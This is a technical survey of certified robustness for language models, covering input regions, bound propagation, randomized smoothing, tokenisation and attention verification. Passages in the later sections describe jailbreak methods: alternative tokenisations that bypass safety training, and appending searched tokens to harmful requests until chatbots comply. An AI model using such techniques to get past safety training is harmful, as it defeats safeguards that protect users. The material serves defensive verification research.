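# What certified input regions can and cannot say about language models

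## What a certificate claims and where a region can be drawn in a token model

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model's output keeps some stated property for every input in a stated set. Testing checks only the inputs that somebody tries. The idea developed in image recognition, after researchers found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also be manipulated, but their inputs are sequences of discrete pieces of text, which can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can.

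Written out, a certificate for a model f at an input x has this form:

for every x′ in R(x), property P holds of f(x′).

A certificate has three parts. The region R(x) is the set of inputs it covers, centred on an input x (for a language model, a prompt). The property P is what must hold for those inputs, for instance "the label stays 'harmful'". The third part is a proof that P holds for every input in R(x). VNN-COMP, an annual contest for programs that verify neural networks, uses much the same division. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit.

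It is useful to distinguish the region, the property and the proof, because each can fall short on its own. A program may correctly prove a property of a region that contains none of the inputs anyone worries about. The region may be right but the property too weak to be useful, or both may be right but the program may not find a proof in the time available. A region also doesn't need a centre. One benchmark in the contest, on controllers for physical systems, requires a safety property to hold at every point of a bounded space of two to six dimensions.

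In practice, the certified property is nearly always that a label does not change, because correctness is hard to define formally. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures. Proving that it labels dogs as dogs would require a mathematical description of which pictures show a dog, and such a description would make the network largely unnecessary. Robustness avoids this problem because it requires only that pictures close to a given one receive the same label.

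### Why image researchers chose small balls

How close two images are depends on how distance is measured. Let δ be the list of changes to an image, one number per pixel. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest single change, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that changed. A norm ball is the set of all points within a fixed distance of a centre. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 equal steps, an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by all 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The second change is a thousand times larger than the first in ℓ0 distance but about thirty times smaller in ℓ∞ norm.

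The argument for small ℓ∞ balls comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range. If no pixel changes by more than that, a classifier's answer should not change, but it may well do so because small changes add up. In a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the worst direction changes the sum by εmn. With 150,528 pixel values and ε = 1/255, the change is about 590m.

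So within a small enough ball, the right label for every point is known without anyone looking at the pictures. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wanted a set of changes that captures perceptual similarity. They took the ℓ∞ ball as one such set and left richer notions of similarity to future research. For pixels, the ball is a good stand-in for "looks the same to a person".

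### Sound and complete verification

A failed attack is weak evidence that no attack would succeed. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran a standard attack within a ball around an image of a handwritten eight. The attack took 200 steps from ten random starting points, and the network still labelled the worst picture it found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same ball found a picture that the network labelled as a two.

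A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, and complete if it can also prove the property in every case where it holds. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as the absence of missed violations and completeness as the absence of false alarms. A certificate requires soundness. Incompleteness is less serious because it only means that the verifier sometimes fails to certify a robust model.

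Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK* that complete verification is NP-complete, so its running time can increase very quickly as networks grow. They add that unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee certifying even a fixed fraction of the true safe radius.

Soundness also has a caveat, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while real networks use rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on cases very near a boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. They still penalise errors heavily, giving a program 10 points for a right answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

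### Two families of proof

Bound propagation works on the network itself. In the simplest form, the region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input value, and the verifier passes the box through the layers one at a time. Gowal and colleagues describe a box by its midpoint μ and half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns the midpoint into Wμ + b and the half-width into |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs. For an increasing function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the verifier applies the function directly to both limits. Finally, it compares the lowest possible score of the right label with the highest possible score of each other label. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

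Interval bounds can be imprecise. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) illustrates this with a toy network whose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, range from −1 to 1. The first layer computes z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so each lies between 0 and 2. The next layer computes z₁ + 3z₂, and intervals give an upper limit of 2 + 3·2 = 8. The true maximum is 6. The value cannot reach 8 because z₁ is 2 only when both inputs equal 1, and z₂ is then 0. A verifier using these intervals to check that the value stays below 7 would therefore raise a false alarm.

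Tighter methods replace the fixed limits with linear functions of the inputs, which account for z₁ and z₂ depending on the same two numbers. This is harder for transformers, the architecture of current language models, because their attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, multiply one uncertain quantity by another. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verification algorithm for transformers, which bounds each such product with a plane.

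*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) points out that a single plane often fits a product badly. Take factors q and k between −1 and 1. The plane q − k + 1 lies on or above the product qk everywhere, but at q = 1, k = −1 it gives 3 where the product is −1. The mirror-image plane, −q + k + 1, is exact there but poor at the opposite corner. The paper's method certifies more by combining the two planes. The paper still describes transformer verification as being at a very early stage, and the size of the models used supports this. The 2026 contest's vision-transformer benchmark uses models of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while chatbots have billions.

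Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. Take any classifier f and build a second classifier g from it. To label an input, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, many times over, and returns the label that f gives most often. Suppose there are two labels and f returns the winning one with probability p_A. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then returns the same label everywhere within the ℓ2 distance

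R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In the proof, the worst case for a shift of δ, among all classifiers that reach p_A at x, is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its winning probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R, so no larger ball can be proved from p_A alone.

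With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. At p_A = 0.9, R drops to 0.64. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower limit from samples, which makes the certificate statistical. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong radius. At that confidence, establishing that p_A is at least 0.99 would take 688 copies, even if they all received the same label.

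The certificate applies only to the averaged model g. The original model f may well change its answer inside the certified radius, so certifying g gives no assurance about a system that deploys f. Gaussian noise also requires coordinates, which raw text lacks, so versions of smoothing for text delete or replace tokens instead.

### From a sentence to a probability

A computer stores the sentence "The cat sat." as a string of 12 characters. A tokenizer, which is a fixed program separate from the network, cuts the string into tokens from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. The result might be the four tokens "The", " cat", " sat" and ".". The model looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers fixed in training. From there the model does arithmetic on real numbers, as an image network does. Its layers transform the four vectors, and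 the last step gives each vocabulary entry a probability of being the next token. To write text, the software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again.

There are several places along this path to draw a region.

The earliest place to draw a region is the input string. A natural measure there is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. For example, "The cat sat." and "The bat sat." are one edit apart. Every member of such a region is a text that somebody could type.

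A region can also be drawn one step later, around the token sequence, using ℓ0 distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. These regions are finite but grow quickly with the number of substitutions allowed. For a four-token sequence and a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, about 200,000 sequences lie within one substitution of the original, and about 15 billion within two.

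Certification methods developed for images can also be applied to token embeddings, because embeddings are vectors with coordinates. Liu and colleagues let the embeddings of chosen words move by up to ε and check whether a classifier of film reviews or similar texts keeps its prediction. But the model's lookup table can produce only the vectors in its rows. A ball of radius ε around one token's embedding contains infinitely many vectors that belong to no token, and it contains a second token only if another row lies within ε of the first.

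The last place a region can be drawn is in the space of sentence embeddings, where a single vector represents a whole text. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP uses this approach. Its designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, turned them all into vectors with a separate language model, and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box containing those vectors. *NLP Verification* (2024) treats the convex hull, the tightest convex shape around such points, as the ideal, and boxes as the simpler substitute in common use. The network being verified in safeNLP is a small classifier that takes these vectors as input and has one hidden layer of 128 units. The proof therefore covers that classifier but not the much larger model that produced the vectors.

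A region can also be defined in the text and then enclosed in a box after the network's first layer. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) starts with a list of permitted substitutions in the text, runs each altered input through the first layer, and encloses the results in a box for bound propagation. The box is used only to prove a claim about the text.

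### One string, many token sequences

Converting a string to tokens introduces a complication that images don't have. Every token sequence decodes to exactly one string, but a string can have several token sequences. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, illustrate this with a toy vocabulary that contains the single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The word "revolution" can then be tokenised in nine ways, including as one token, as "re", "v", "ol", "ution", or as ten separate letters. The tokenizer always returns the same one, called the canonical tokenisation. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, note that the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text.

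*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that, for ordinary text, the canonical tokenisation alone accounts for nearly all the probability that a model assigns to a string. But models can perform worse when given alternative tokenisations as input. Across 20 benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its performance on randomly chosen tokenisations, while OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1%. Steger and colleagues measured a 29.8% fall in accuracy for a smaller Llama model trained only on canonical tokenisations. They also cite Geh and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that an attacker can break a model's safety training by searching for a different tokenisation of a request, without changing its text.

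*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests models on the set of all tokenisations of one string, so that any difference in output must come from the segmentation. This set would also be an unusually good region to certify, because every sequence in it encodes the same text and so has the same meaning. A certificate over strings does not cover the set, because if the tokenizer is part of the certified system, the model receives only canonical sequences. The proof therefore does not extend to someone who can submit tokens directly.

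### Four positions

Researchers disagree about which of these regions is worth certifying. Some favour continuous regions in embedding space, where methods from image recognition carry over with the least change. Others define the region by a number of edits, so that every member is a text or token sequence that could occur. A third group deliberately includes inputs that no text can produce, reasoning that a model that behaves well on the whole region will also behave well on the real texts in it. A fourth group drops the centre prompt and looks for guarantees that don't start from a particular input.

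They differ on what text a region contains besides its centre, whether texts close together in it have similar meanings, and what a certificate guarantees once the model writes text instead of picking a label. The remaining question, from AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), is whether the failures its researchers fear lie in any region that could be specified beforehand.

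## The case for continuous regions in embedding space

If each position in a twenty-word sentence has six acceptable options, counting the original word, there are 6²⁰ possible sentences, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Running a classifier on all of them at a million per second would take about 116 years.

A continuous region lets a verifier cover every allowed text without listing them. Let T be the set of allowed texts and S any region of embedding space that contains all their embeddings. If the verifier proves that the label stays the same everywhere in S, the label is also the same for every text in T, because each text's embedding is a point in S. The verifier needs only a description of S, which can be short even when T is enormous.

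S will also contain vectors that belong to no text. These don't affect soundness, but if the label changes at one of them, the verifier raises a false alarm. Some researchers want these extra vectors in S for their own sake. Others try to make S tight enough to keep false alarms rare and simple enough for a verifier to propagate through a network.

### A box around each word's substitutes

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give each position i in a text a list Lᵢ of permitted words, including the original. An attacker may replace every word at once, as long as each replacement comes from the list for its position. The region is built as follows:

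1. Look up the vector φ(w) of every word w in Lᵢ.
2. For each coordinate j, record the smallest and the largest value of φ(w)ⱼ over the list.
3. Treat these limits as a box for position i. The boxes for all positions together enclose every allowed sentence.
4. Pass the boxes through the network by bound propagation and check whether the right label still wins in the worst case.

The first step takes 120 lookups for the twenty-word sentence. The work grows with the sum of the list lengths, while the number of sentences grows with their product.

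The box can be too large. Suppose that word vectors have two coordinates, that "good" is (1.0, 0.2), "great" is (1.2, 0.3) and "fine" is (0.6, 0.1), and that a classifier labels a one-word review positive when 2x − y − 1 is above zero. All three reviews are positive, with scores of 0.8 for "good", 1.1 for "great" and 0.1 for "fine". The box runs from 0.6 to 1.2 in x and from 0.1 to 0.3 in y. Its worst corner is (0.6, 0.3), which combines the x of "fine" with the y of "great", and the score there is 1.2 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.1. The verifier therefore can't certify the review, even though no word has that vector.

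The convex hull of the three points, here a triangle, gives a tighter bound. A linear score always takes its lowest value over a hull at a corner, and the corners are the word embeddings. The lowest score is therefore 0.1, so the proof succeeds.

Keeping the exact hull through a deep network is impractical because each layer bends it into a more complicated shape. Jia and colleagues instead change the coordinates by passing each word vector through a small trained layer, then draw the box around that layer's outputs. In the example, a layer that computed u = 2x − y would turn the three words into 1.8, 2.1 and 1.1. The box in u runs from 1.1 to 2.1, so the score u − 1 is at least 0.1, and the box certifies as much as the hull did.

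### A simplex for a limited number of changes

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, published in the same year, limits the attacker to δ substitutions in the whole text. A box can't enforce this limit. If δ is three, a box that contains every sentence with three changed words also contains the sentences in which all the words have changed.

The paper instead uses a simplex, which generalizes a triangle to higher dimensions. The vector x₀ represents the original sentence by concatenating its word vectors, and p₁, …, p_M represent the sentences that differ from it by one permitted substitution. For δ = 1, the region is the convex hull of x₀ and these M points. A larger δ stretches the region away from x₀, so its corners are x₀ and the points x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀).

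The stretched shape contains every sentence with up to δ substitutions at different positions. For δ = 2, let d₁ and d₂ be the changes that two substitutions make to the vector. The sentence with both is

x₀ + d₁ + d₂ = ½(x₀ + 2d₁) + ½(x₀ + 2d₂),

which is the midpoint between two corners. With δ substitutions, the same argument gives each corner a weight of 1/δ, and with fewer, x₀ takes up the remaining weight.

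For twenty words with five alternatives each, M is 100, so the simplex has 101 corners whatever δ is. With δ = 3, it covers 147,351 sentences. The stretching adds some slack. With δ = 2, if one substitution lowers a linear score by 0.7 and another lowers it by 0.1, the two together lower it by 0.8, but the simplex has a corner where the score falls by 1.4.

After the network's first layer, the method draws a box around the outputs for these corners. If that layer is linear and followed by an increasing function, the box's limits are exact for the simplex.

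### What the 2019 experiments found

Jia and colleagues tested their method on two tasks. One was labelling IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The other was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, using sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset. A word could be replaced only by one of its eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors that keeps antonyms apart, and a language model filtered out replacements that made the text implausible. The median film review had 10³¹ variants, and the maximum was 10²⁷¹.

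The simplex paper used sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST) and news articles sorted by topic (AG News). It allowed either synonym substitutions or typos that hit a neighbouring key. At least for two or three changes, there were few enough variants to check one by one, so the true worst case is known.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "After attack" is the share of texts that a network still labels correctly after a search for a variant that it mislabels. The last column is the share that it labels correctly in every variant. For IMDB and SNLI, this includes only the texts for which interval bounds prove it, so the true figure may be higher. For SST and AG News, the figure comes from the exhaustive check.

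| Task and permitted changes | Training | Unaltered text | After attack | Every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, any number of words | ordinary | 89 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| | on the bounds | 81 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| SNLI, any number of words | ordinary | 83 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| | on the bounds | 79 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| SST, up to 3 typing errors | ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| | on attacks | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
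| | on the bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| | on attacks | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| | on the bounds | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| AG News, up to 2 typing errors | ordinary | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| | on attacks | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| | on the bounds | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

The IMDB rows are for a convolutional network, which reads short windows of words, and the SNLI rows are for a network that simply adds up word vectors. An ordinary network is almost impossible to certify with boxes, so both papers trained networks for the purpose. At each training step, Jia and colleagues minimised

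(1 − κ) · (loss on the real text) + κ · (upper bound on the loss over the region),

where κ sets the weight of the second term. They started with a small region and enlarged it gradually. Using the full region from the start cost the convolutional network 5 points of certified accuracy. A network trained like this learns weights for which interval bounds are tight. On IMDB, the attack gives an upper limit of 75.0% on the share of reviews that are safe in every variant, and the certificate gives a lower limit of 74.2%.

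Obtaining the guarantee reduces accuracy on unaltered text by 8 points on IMDB and 4 on SNLI. But certifying 1,000 film reviews took only 5 seconds, while attacking the same reviews took more than three hours.

The strongest evidence for certifying a network rather than attacking it comes from the results on typing errors. A network trained on attacks classified 74.9% of SST sentences correctly under the same kind of attack, but an exhaustive check found that it classified only 25.8% correctly in every variant. For example, the attack missed that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" changed the network's label from negative to positive. An exhaustive check of one SST sentence had to cover 1,436,026 variants with up to three typing errors, while interval bounds need only two passes through the network for any sentence.

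### Training the embeddings to fit the region

Synonyms need vectors that are close together but not identical. Giving them all the same vector would automatically make a network robust to substitutions, but when Jia and colleagues tried to group words this way, they found that synonyms form long chains. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

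The small trained layer in front of the box is one way to arrange this. Without it, or with the box drawn before it, Jia and colleagues could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data. Training on the bounds also shrank the intervals around the transformed vectors.

The simplex paper attributed loose bounds to ordinary embeddings, which don't necessarily put synonyms near each other, so the corners of the simplex can be far apart. It therefore repeated the synonym experiments with "counter-fitted" vectors, which earlier researchers had adjusted by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. The share of sentences that interval bounds could verify rose by up to 33.2%, with the biggest gain for a network with ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly.

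These results show that the enclosure argument works in practice for shallow classifiers and a fixed list of substitutes. The certificate does not cover synonyms missing from that list. The regions also assume a fixed number of words or characters. Jia and colleagues leave insertions and deletions to future work, and they call it an open question whether interval bounds would be useful for systems that generate text, such as translators. According to the simplex paper, its bounds will probably loosen as networks get deeper.

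### Why attention is hard to bound

Research on transformers has mostly used a simpler region, a ball around each token's embedding. A ball needs no list of synonyms, and its size is set by one number, the radius ε. If the ball is large enough to contain the vectors of a word's substitutes, the enclosure argument still applies. If it isn't, the certificate covers only changes to the vectors, which matter when an attacker can feed vectors directly into the model. Liu and colleagues add that the same methods work for audio and images, where inputs are already continuous.

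The obstacle is the attention layer. At each position in the text, it multiplies the token's vector by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score for position i attending to position j is the dot product of query i and key j. Softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output at position i is the weighted average of the values.

Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and all four can be uncertain. Jia and colleagues had already bounded such products with intervals, using the fact that a product's smallest and largest values are among the four products of its factors' limits. With this rule, a small attention model trained on the bounds reached 72.4% certified accuracy on SNLI. But the rule ignores any connection between the factors. If the query and the key both equal the same uncertain number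 t between −1 and 1, their product is t², which is never negative, yet the interval rule gives a lower bound of −1.

Interval bounds lose information at the softmax in a similar way. The upper limit of each weight comes from setting that token's score to its maximum and all the others to their minimums. The weights can't all reach their upper limits at once, because they must add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens whose weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. The three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token gets the most attention. Taken separately, the intervals would allow the first two weights to both be 0.5.

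### Tighter planes

The upper plane that Shi and colleagues used for each product in their 2020 method follows from a short calculation. Let a query coordinate q lie between q⁻ and q⁺ and a key coordinate k between k⁻ and k⁺. Neither q − q⁻ nor k⁺ − k can be negative, so

(q − q⁻)(k⁺ − k) ≥ 0, which rearranges to qk ≤ k⁺q + q⁻k − q⁻k⁺.

The right-hand side is linear in q and k, so a verifier can sum such bounds over all coordinates and carry them to the next layer, along with similar linear bounds for softmax and the other operations.

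Starting from (q⁺ − q)(k − k⁻) ≥ 0 gives the mirror-image plane, k⁻q + q⁺k − q⁺k⁻. Taking whichever plane is lower at each point would be best, but the result is no longer a plane, and the number of pieces would multiply from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues instead use a mixture,

(1 − α) · (first plane) + α · (second plane), with α between 0 and 1.

An average of two upper bounds is also an upper bound, so every choice of α is sound, and α = 0 recovers the 2020 method. One version of the program uses a quick rule to set α to 0 or 1 for each product. The other improves all the αs step by step, much as training improves a network's weights, until it runs out of time or proves that the right label scores highest.

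They compared both versions with the 2020 method on 1,400 tasks, using ten models that classify reviews. In each task, one word's vector could move, and the program searched for the largest ball it could certify. On single-layer models, the three methods performed about equally. On six-layer models, the quick rule certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as the 2020 method's, and the adjustable version up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model, the gain reached about 2.7 times.

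The adjustable version is much slower. For six-layer models on film reviews, it averaged 974 seconds per task on two graphics processors, compared with 11 seconds for the 2020 method and 13 seconds for the quick rule. The quick rule sometimes certified less than the 2020 method, while the adjustable version did so in only one task.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a region of the form

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₘgₘ, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1,

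where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ, called generators, are the directions in which a point can move. Different numbers in the network can share the same αᵢ, so the verifier knows that they move together. If x = α₁ and y = α₁, the difference x − y is exactly 0. Intervals would allow anything from −2 to 2.

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues applied zonotopes to transformers in 2021 with a verifier called DeepT. They introduced a "multi-norm" zonotope, in which a norm can limit some of the αs jointly, so the shape can represent an ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball as well as a box. Liu and colleagues credit this work with making certification faster and more precise.

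Zhang and colleagues also keep products of the αs. An attention score in the first layer of some transformers is then an exact quadratic expression in the αs, which the verifier bounds term by term. It takes a square such as α₁² to lie between 0 and 1, whereas multiplying intervals would give −1 to 1. The method also makes the attention weights add up to 1.

The method's most basic certificate guarantees that a given attention head, one of several units that run side by side in a layer, gives its largest weight to the same token at every point in the region. Researchers often infer what a head does from a few inputs, and this certificate tests whether the behaviour survives small changes to them. Earlier work had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, as detectors of repeated names. At a radius of 0.0005, the method certified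 one head on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one.

### How large a model verifiers could handle in 2026

Applying such a method layer after layer fails quickly because the errors compound. On a four-layer toy transformer, the share of attention patterns that Zhang and colleagues could certify fell to 12.5% at the third layer and 0% at the fourth. They therefore replaced all the layers below the one of interest with a single linear approximation around the original input, plus an allowance for its error. On the same model and at the same radius, this raised the certified share to 95% at the third layer and 85% at the fourth.

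The table shows their results for models that other researchers had already trained. All tokens move at once within an ℓ∞ ball. BERT-tiny, a small text classifier, has 4.4 million parameters and GPT-2 medium has 355 million. The "survived attack" column gives the share of cases in which an attack found no counterexample.

| Model and certified property | Radius | Certified | Survived attack | Time per input |
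|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, label of a review | 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2 small, most likely next token | 0.0005 | 98% | 100% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 small, most likely next token | 0.001 | 92% | 96% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 small, most likely next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 small, top token in first-layer attention | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2 small, top token in second-layer attention | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
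| GPT-2 medium, top token in second-layer attention | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 s |

These radii are small, less than a tenth of the distance between the two closest tokens in BERT-tiny's vocabulary. The samples are small too. The GPT-2 medium result comes from three inputs of eight tokens each and covers the attention in one of 24 layers, not the model's output. Doubling the radius reduces that model's certified share to 13.5%. The time for second-layer attention in GPT-2 small is also uncertain, because a more detailed account in the same paper totals about 220 seconds per input.

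Most of these figures rest on sampled estimates. The allowance for error should cover the largest change in the network's slopes anywhere in the ball, but nobody can compute that efficiently for a transformer. The method instead measures the change at 30 points, takes the largest value and adds a safety margin. Sampling can miss the true maximum, and the method gives no confidence level for the result, so only the first-layer row in the table can count as a certificate.

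The next-token results depend on sampling. The method compares the leading token directly with its 19 closest rivals. For the other 50,237 tokens in the vocabulary, it uses a bound on how far the model's final internal vector can move. It sets this bound by estimating the distance from 20 random points and doubling the estimate. An earlier draft multiplied the estimate by 1.5, and an attack changed the predicted token for two certified inputs. With doubling, attacks found no counterexample to the output certificates in 450 combinations of input and radius, but the certified share at radius 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%.

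Zhang and colleagues point out that a fully proved allowance could replace the sampled one. On the four-layer toy model, however, the proved allowance was roughly 75 to 2,000 times as large, so using it would leave little to certify.

Another set of figures in the paper can't be right as reported. For the first layer of GPT-2 small, the paper also certifies that a chosen token keeps at least a fifth of the attention. At a radius of 0.005, it reports certifying this in 85.4% of 480 cases, but only 44.8% survived the attack. At least 40% of the cases would then be both certified and refuted, which is impossible if the method is sound. The method uses no sampled allowance in this layer, so the error must be in the bounds or the evaluation. The paper's statement that it found no unsound certificates holds only for its output tests.

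The method also works with regions other than balls. In an experiment relevant to the enclosure argument, Zhang and colleagues built a zonotope containing five paraphrases of a review, all with the same number of tokens. It was up to 3,500 times as wide as the ball they had used for the same model, BERT-tiny. Inside the ball, both first-layer heads passed every test. Inside the zonotope, the method could certify the top token for one head in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the set of paraphrases, and for the other in 0% to 57%.

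### Where the difficulty comes from

A certificate can fail because the model is fragile or because the bound is loose, and most verifiers can't show which. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) studies how loose the bounds must be for a single attention head. Softmax is the easy part, because if each score can vary independently between two limits and the values are fixed, sorting the values is enough to find the exact worst case.

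The product of query and key makes the problem hard. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even when only two tokens vary in boxes and one of them supplies the query. Once the score can vary by a little more than 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. So even the best polynomial-time verifier will give loose certificates over a box for some heads.

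A verifier also loses precision when it bounds operations one at a time. Suppose a score is the sum of two uncertain products that always cancel. A verifier that bounds each product separately adds up two worst cases that can't occur together. Zhang and colleagues' second-layer results for GPT-2 small fit this account. Linear bounds on each product certified 0.2% of cases, while plain intervals applied after combining the products certified 26.9%.

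Ataei's own method treats all the products together, and its error shrinks with the square of the radius. On every head of GPT-2 small, it gave tighter bounds than the standard linear methods, typically by a factor of four to twenty. It is slow, taking a median of 22 seconds for a head that reads five tokens and 382 seconds for one that reads thirteen, and it covers only one head at a time.

The most surprising result concerns lists of words. For a single head, the exact worst case over listed substitutes takes only polynomial time, although the number of sentences is exponential. The output of a head, read along one direction, is a ratio,

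Σ e^{sⱼ}hⱼ / Σ e^{sⱼ},

where sⱼ is the score of token j and hⱼ its value. The ratio exceeds a threshold λ exactly when Σ e^{sⱼ}(hⱼ − λ) is positive. Once the query word is fixed, each term of this sum depends on one word only, so the program can choose the worst option for each position separately.

Suppose one token is fixed with score 0 and value 0, and the other can be either a word with score 0 and value 1 or a word with score 1 and value 0.8. For λ = 0.55, the fixed token contributes −0.55 and the better option contributes 0.25e, or about 0.68. The sum is positive, so the output can exceed 0.55. For λ = 0.6, the best sum is about −0.06, so the output can't reach 0.6. Narrowing λ this way gives the exact maximum, about 0.58. For the sentence with twenty words and six options, the program would repeat the search for each of the six possible query words, using about 700 scores in total.

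For a single attention head, a list of words is easier to handle exactly than the box drawn around it. This advantage ends after the first layer, because the vector at a position then depends on all the words that position has attended to, and the number of possible vectors grows with the number of sentences. A verifier for a whole transformer still has to enclose those vectors in some continuous shape, even when the permitted texts form a short list.

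## The case for counting edits to the text

People attack chatbots by submitting text, so they can't add 0.001 to one coordinate of an embedding. Researchers who count edits therefore want a region that contains only texts or token sequences an attacker could submit, and a radius in units anyone can check, such as "any three words". Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher make this argument in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) (Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance). They add that strong published attacks already work within such limits.

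Boxes around embeddings approximate these regions poorly. If an attacker may replace any one character in a text, the box for each position has to contain the vector of every character in the alphabet. Together, the boxes contain every text of that length, and no useful classifier gives all of those the same label. Lists of permitted substitutes avoid this by restricting the attacker, but they still leave out insertions and deletions.

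Most certificates for edits therefore use randomized smoothing, which works for models of any size. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used it in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* to certify detectors built on chat models as large as GPT-4o. They also found that attacks are a poor test of defences that rely on randomness. Their attack adds 20 tokens to a harmful request and searches for tokens that make a chatbot comply. The chatbots refused at most 2% of the attacked requests under four defences without randomness, but 62% to 88% under three defences that randomly alter the prompt. Chen and colleagues doubt that the randomized defences are really so robust, since 20 freely chosen tokens are enough to change what a request means, and successful prompts may still exist even though randomness makes them harder to find.

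### Hiding tokens at random

Let f be a detector that scores each prompt from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The smoothed detector g makes many copies of a prompt, replaces each token in each copy with a mask symbol with probability β, and averages f's scores. It flags the prompt if the average is at least a threshold τ. Let p_A be the average for a harmful prompt x, and suppose an attacker changes d tokens of x to get x′. We can find p_adv, the lowest average that x′ could have, in four steps.

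1. Divide the masked copies of x into those that hide all d changed positions and those that show at least one of them. The first group has probability β^d and the second has probability 1 − β^d.
2. The two prompts differ only at the changed positions, so both produce each copy in the first group with the same probability. This group therefore adds the same amount, A, to both averages.
3. Each copy in the second group shows a token of x that x′ doesn't have at that position, so x′ can never produce it. Since f is at most 1, this group adds at most 1 − β^d to p_A. So A is at least p_A − (1 − β^d).
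4. The other copies of x′ can't pull its average below A, because f is never negative.

The result is

p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d).

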